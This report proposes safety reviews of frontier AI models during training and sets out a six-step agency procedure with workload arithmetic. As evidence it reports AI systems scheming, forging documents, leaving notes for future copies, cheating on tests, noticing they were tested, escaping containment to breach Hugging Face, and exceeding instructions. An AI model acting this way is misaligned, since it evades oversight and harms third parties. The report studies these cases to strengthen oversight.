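Some abilities appear suddenly, and researchers have looked for warning signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked when small public models learned to copy a repeated sequence. At one checkpoint the models could barely do this, but an internal pattern known to precede the skill had already reached about ten times its starting level. By the next checkpoint, the models had learned the skill. In four of the five sets of models, this pattern gave an earlier warning than the model's overall prediction error did.

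But both the internal pattern and the prediction error were better guides than the researchers had predicted. The researchers also knew which internal pattern to look for. A reviewer who wanted early warning of hacking ability would first have to find a similar pattern for a much more complicated skill.

Forecasters who relied on past trends missed the jump to Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's blog post, estimated from a graph that the model gained about 8 points on a general capability index in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The writer admitted to having "completely failed to anticipate this". Anthropic had better information because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Those signs prompted the 24-hour review. Checkpoints may therefore be most useful for correcting forecasts the developer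 made before training.

### Cases in which versions differed

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any frontier model it had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the snapshot tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally, and Anthropic published this advice in its safety report (Fortune, 2025).

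Anthropic had made similar observations and linked them to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It trained the model further to reduce this tendency before release. Apollo doesn't seem to have repeated its tests on the final version, so the evidence that the training worked came from Anthropic.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. In the first round of testing, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. These results suggest that the newer checkpoint is more capable, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure, because two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

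Other evidence makes a real improvement much more likely. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen hacking tests. The version that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. An earlier version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend. The two versions were therefore perhaps four or five months of progress apart.

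This confused the public debate. Some critics thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found that these critics were relying partly on tests of the earlier version. AISI's first results had also understated what Anthropic's partners could do with the model.

Sometimes a developer just decides that old results still apply to a changed model. For its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI ran some tests on a "near-final" checkpoint. In the system card text, reposted as *Scope of testing*, OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged the earlier results applicable. Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's tests had largely been run on something other than the released model. OpenAI may have been right, but it could have shown this by rerunning a few of the tests on the released version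 and publishing both sets of scores.

There is no agreed test of when two checkpoints are similar enough. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. This would prove whether the released model is the one reviewers tested, but not whether a difference matters, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a new hash.

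### Safe results and dangerous results

Testers need only one success to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a safe result means only that nothing they tried worked. More training can later give the model the dangerous capability, and a user with better tools or more computing time may succeed where the testers failed.

The cases involving ability fit this argument well. An early Mythos Preview snapshot failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and a later one succeeded at what was probably the same simulation. By contrast, the early finding that the model could take over a company network still held for the newer checkpoint. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety policy. In September, the company named Astra its first model at that level. *Pacing model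 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's response to the August evidence.

These cases can't show how often early results hold, because testers and journalists are more likely to publicise a surprise than a repeat of an old result. Further training can make a model worse at some tasks, but a cautious reviewer would treat a dangerous ability found in earlier tests as still present until new tests, with at least as much elicitation, failed to find it.

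Bad behaviour in an intermediate checkpoint may not persist in the released model, because developers deliberately train it away. Apollo's warning applied to the early Opus 4 snapshot and may not have applied to the released model. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use of Mythos Preview. Nearly all involved earlier versions, and the company adjusted the training in response. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but Anthropic saw no severe cases like the earlier ones.

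So the claim that dangerous results carry over better than safe ones is sound for abilities but much weaker for behaviour. Still, even after a developer says it has fixed a problem, the early finding gives reviewers something specific to retest. Safe behavioural results don't carry over well either, as the 24-hour review showed. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggested that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

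An early test also saves more time when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. If reviewers discover during training that a model can take over a network, the developer can start work on safeguards before training ends. Reviewers who find nothing still have to repeat the test before release.

### Reusing the tests

Building a realistic test can take far longer than running it. AISI reused the company network from an earlier test for both the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5. Anthropic likewise built a simulation from an incident involving its Mythos 5 model, which happened during an exercise in which Anthropic had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It then ran the simulation on two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

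The scores are less stable. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the same deception tests on several models. More capable models schemed more on average, but results varied widely, and some of those models schemed less on particular tasks. When Apollo reran the tests on o1, it did not get identical results. A reviewer could have kept the tests and discarded the old scores with little loss.

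*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether methods carry over to newer models. It calibrated several ways of estimating ability on models from one half-year and applied them to eight models from the next. One method, in which judges compared models in pairs, worked even for models more capable than any in the calibration group. But the size of the errors varied considerably between periods, and the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models from early 2025. A method may therefore work for a more capable model of a familiar kind but fail when developers change how they train models.

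A test also stops being useful when it becomes too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main suite every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Epoch AI found that scores on several hacking tests were so close to the maximum that they could hide the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a reviewer used one of these tests to compare a release candidate with the last checkpoint, the two could get nearly the same score even though one was much more capable.

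Cheating can also make a test unreliable. When METR ran its established software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. A reviewer that changes how a test counts cheating has to rescore the earlier checkpoints the same way before comparing them with the release candidate. Rescoring requires the full transcripts of the earlier attempts as well as the scores.

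## An early-review procedure for frontier AI models

Several organisations have called for safety reviews while a frontier model is still in training. Most of them want to catch dangers that arise before release, and they say little about saving time at release. But a review during training would also complete some of the work that release requires, so one procedure could serve both purposes.

### Proposals for review during training

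METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, makes the main safety argument for early review. Testing before release suits products that mostly endanger their users, such as cars and toys, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes during training. A developer can end some risks by withdrawing a model from use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

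METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary. It wanted developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The think tank CFG goes further in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. It wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build at all, and to require safety guarantees before development starts. But a reviewer could check such a guarantee only against a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and these forecasts are still poor.

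Other proposals rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments for deploying a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training. Training and deployment need different evidence, because a case for release might argue that filters block dangerous requests, while a case for training has to argue, before anyone knows what the model can do, that it can't do serious damage.

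According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documents for training also set out internal checks. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case, the company should start a plan to pause every affected run.

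According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also recommend using training checkpoints to attack the company's isolated test computers and find gaps. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It acknowledged its new requirements slowed releases. These are good rules, but the people with veto power are OpenAI employees.

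In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legally required outside checks. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors.

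On the same day, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable models may become until developers can show adequate safeguards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, so reviewers could use it to decide when to examine a checkpoint. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

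### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A review that began only when OpenAI planned a release would therefore never have examined that model.

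The trouble had started on 12 May, when an AI agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared server, although they were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, testing resumed, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. As with the 737 MAX, some staff had information that did not reach the people making the decisions.

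Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem. A review of training records in June might have caught it. OpenAI later found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. But it found this with monitoring tools it had improved after the breach, so an outsider in June could easily have missed it too.

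### Six steps from plan to release

The procedure below is original to this report. It assumes a public agency with technical reviewers, some of whom may come from licensed outside evaluators. It applies to every model above an agreed level of computing power or ability, even if the developer wants it only for research.

| Step | Input | Output | Who decides | What triggers repeat work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
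| Notice and plan | Planned compute, data, training environments, security and internal uses | A numbered baseline and a list of problems to fix | The agency's project lead | A larger run, a new training method or a new use |
| Requirements and tests | The developer's safety claims and proposed tests | Agreed claims, tests and pass marks | The agency, after outside experts comment | A new risk, or a test that has become too easy |
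| Approval of methods | Test code, trial results on older models, containment and monitoring designs | Approval with stated conditions | Specialists in each method | A model or setting outside those conditions |
| Checkpoint reviews | Checkpoints, training transcripts and incident reports | Dated findings, and a decision to continue, fix or hold | The project lead | Further training that could change a finding, or a serious incident |
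| Change log | Every planned or unplanned change since the baseline | A list of findings that stand, need a spot check or have lapsed | The developer reports changes and the agency sorts the findings | A new entry, or a change the developer failed to report |
| Final check | The release candidate, its safeguards, tools and deployment settings | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | Two senior reviewers, one new to the project | Any later change to the model or its protections |

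Suppose a developer plans three months of pre-training and two months of post-training. The developer sends its plan to the agency two months before it starts, and the agency has one month to raise concerns. If the agency misses that deadline, the developer can begin pre-training. But the developer can't let the model run code or use tools until specialists have approved the containment, because the Hugging Face incident arose from that kind of training.

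The two sides then write the requirements as claims that evidence could disprove, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recommends. One claim might be that training has not rewarded the model for undermining its developer's controls. For each claim, they agree on the tests, how much computing time the model gets, and what result counts as a failure. They also agree on how far a score can move between a checkpoint and the release candidate before reviewers have to repeat the work.

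Specialists try the tests on an older model and approve them within limits, so that nobody relies on a test that has become too easy. For example, they might approve a test only for models that fail at least a fifth of the tasks.

Reviewers examine checkpoints at the end of pre-training, partway through post-training, and before most employees can use the model. They record which checkpoint each finding came from and what would invalidate it. A finding of a dangerous ability stands until equally strong tests fail to detect that ability, while a safe result lapses after any further training that could affect it. The developer also reports serious incidents, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, within days, so that reviewers can examine the training records before the run produces another checkpoint.

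The developer can have some changes approved in advance, as makers of medical devices do with change control plans. For example, it might be free to add coding exercises that pass an approved network check, but not exercises that give the model live internet access. It still has to log each addition.

During the last two weeks, the reviewers check that the release candidate matches the log and rerun a sample of the earlier tests. If a score has moved too far, they repeat all the tests on that subject. They also attack the final safeguards and test the tools and permissions customers will get, which they could not fully assess before.

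### A worked example

Suppose a full review takes 60 reviewer-weeks, and ten reviewers have two weeks between the finished release candidate and the planned launch. They can do 20 reviewer-weeks of work, so earlier findings that still hold have to cover the other 40.

In the earlier model, the work left at the end is W(1 − fs), where W is the total work, f is the share of it that reviewers attempt early, and s is the share of that early work that carries over. If W is 60, reviewers can meet the launch date only if no more than 20 is left, so fs must be at least about 0.67. If they attempt 80 per cent of the work early, s must be at least 0.83. If they attempt less than two-thirds of it early, they will miss the launch date even if all the early work carries over.

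| Case | Early reviewer-weeks | Left at the end | Weeks for ten reviewers | Delay in weeks | Total reviewer-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early review | 0 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 60 |
| f = 0.8, s = 0.83 | 48 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
| f = 0.8, s = 0.5 | 48 | 36 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 84 |

When s falls to 0.5, the launch slips by 1.6 weeks. The developer is still better off than with no early review, when the delay would be four weeks, but the agency does 40 per cent more work. The agency could avoid the delay by putting 18 reviewers on the final check, if it could find that many and the work could be divided evenly among them.

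An average can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 30 of the 48 early weeks go on plans, security and building tests, and 18 on testing checkpoints. If 90 per cent of the work on plans, security and tests still applies, it covers 27 of the 40 weeks needed. Checkpoint testing must cover the other 13, so about 72 per cent of it must still apply. That seems optimistic for a model that is still changing. If only a third still applies, the launch slips by about five days.

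If checking which findings still apply takes four of the last 20 reviewer-weeks, s has to reach 0.92 to avoid any delay.

A delay of one or two weeks would still matter to developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called his company's six-week postponement "very substantial", because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not solve this problem, because it would restrict only the model's use in developing its successors. Ten reviewers could finish all 60 reviewer-weeks of work within 60 days, even without starting early, but the company could release the model to customers before the wait was over.

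### Objections

Letting in outsiders gives thieves and rivals more ways to get at a model. Reviewers can reduce the danger to the weights by testing the model on the developer's machines and never taking a copy. Plans are harder to protect because people remember them. The agency could show the full plan to only a few of its staff and bar them from joining the developer's competitors for a time. It also needs a clear legal channel for the developer's employees to talk to reviewers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed over its rules on sensitive information said they had acted within their duties. Even with good rules, early review would add some risk of leaks.

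The shortage of reviewers is probably the most serious practical problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that three outside researchers had six days on site after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or left out key details. Early review adds to the workload. If five developers each release six models a year and each reviewer works 45 weeks, the agency would need 40 reviewers without early review, about 45 with it at s = 0.83, and 56 at s = 0.5.

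Those numbers are small compared with what developers spend on training, so money should not be an obstacle, though finding 45 people with the right skills may be. The agency can save effort by reviewing closely related models together. For example, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If those models share most of their training, a full separate review of each would make little sense.

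Developers also object that they can't plan training in such detail, because they change it as results come in. The log can record those changes as they happen, so the plan doesn't have to predict them all. But if the developer switches to an unfamiliar training method halfway through, many findings will lapse and the final check will take longer. That delay is reasonable, because the reviewers no longer know enough about the model.

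Some of the models that reviewers study will never be released. If the developer abandons one model in four after the early work, the average reviewer time per released model rises from 68 weeks to 84, even with carry-over of 0.83. Some of the work on abandoned models may still be useful. Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too deceptive and exceeded its instructions, but hoped to train later models from the same base. Findings about the base model could carry over to those later models. If the purpose of review is to prevent harm during training, an abandoned model needs it as much as a released one.

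Reviewers can test a copy of a checkpoint while training continues, though they need computing power to do so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. Holds are much more disruptive. After the breach, the company paused some training for two weeks, and tighter security further delayed its research. The agency should therefore let training continue by default and order a hold only for problems that could do harm during training. Earlier checks might also prevent some emergency pauses.

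A less obvious danger is approval creep, where an agency keeps adding steps that need its permission, or where developers and reviewers start to treat early advice as a promise of approval. Under this procedure, the developer needs approval for only three things: the containment for training with code or tools, widespread internal use, and release. The agency should have to publicly justify any addition to this list and drop it after two years unless experience shows that it helps. Every early finding should also state that the release candidate may still fail. Including one senior reviewer who is new to the project, as in the safeguards against capture, makes it easier for the agency to refuse approval.

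Finally, large laboratories can afford staff to deal with an agency. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. A high threshold for review would exempt most small companies, and those that build on a reviewed model could cite the review's findings. The agency could also charge newcomers less and publish its tests after it stops using them. But a start-up that wants to train its own frontier model would still face nearly the same review as its largest competitors, which would have had more influence over the tests.

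### What reviewers need the power to do

Early findings will matter only if developers have to act on them. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their results have little influence on development decisions. Reviewers need access to checkpoints, training records and staff, including for models the developer plans to keep private. The developer should have to answer each serious finding in writing, and the agency needs the power to stop training, internal use or release until it gets an adequate answer.

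The threshold for using that power also matters. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

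Most early findings would not meet that test. When an agent in OpenAI's training run first reached the internet in May, few people would have called it an imminent threat to 50 lives. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill. Amodei's November proposal is broader because it would let the government block training when a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

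The length of a hold could depend on the strength of the evidence. The agency might be able to stop part of a run for ten working days if it had reasonable grounds for concern. To stop it for longer, the agency would need evidence that the developer had failed an agreed requirement, and the developer could appeal. In return, the agency should not reopen an approved method unless one of its conditions has failed or important new evidence has appeared. Without that commitment, developers would gain little from submitting evidence early.

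### Voluntary and mandatory versions

A developer and an outside evaluator could start a voluntary version by signing a contract that covers all six steps, in which the developer promises to wait for the final check. But if only half the early work carried over, 16 reviewer-weeks of work would remain on launch day, and the developer could release the model anyway. It could also leave its research models out of the contract, or end the contract after an unwelcome finding. The White House accord would not prevent any of this, because it is voluntary too.

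Competition makes these promises harder to keep. OpenAI said its pause in September had put it at a disadvantage, and cited this as a reason for common standards. A mandatory version would apply the same waiting rules to every developer above the threshold, including for models they never release. Current legal duties may not cover much of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with EU and Californian law, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

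The law would have to state the agency's deadlines as well as the developer's duties. Otherwise a shortage of reviewers could turn the two-week final check into an open-ended wait. Particular tests would be hard to correct if Congress wrote them into the law, so the agency should be able to update them after public comment.

The US may not get such a law soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that AI legislation had largely stalled, although Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may push a bill despite White House resistance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could run a voluntary trial of the procedure on one model from each company and publish the hours reviewers spent and the share of their early findings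 that survived. Congress could then use the measured values of W and s to set deadlines.
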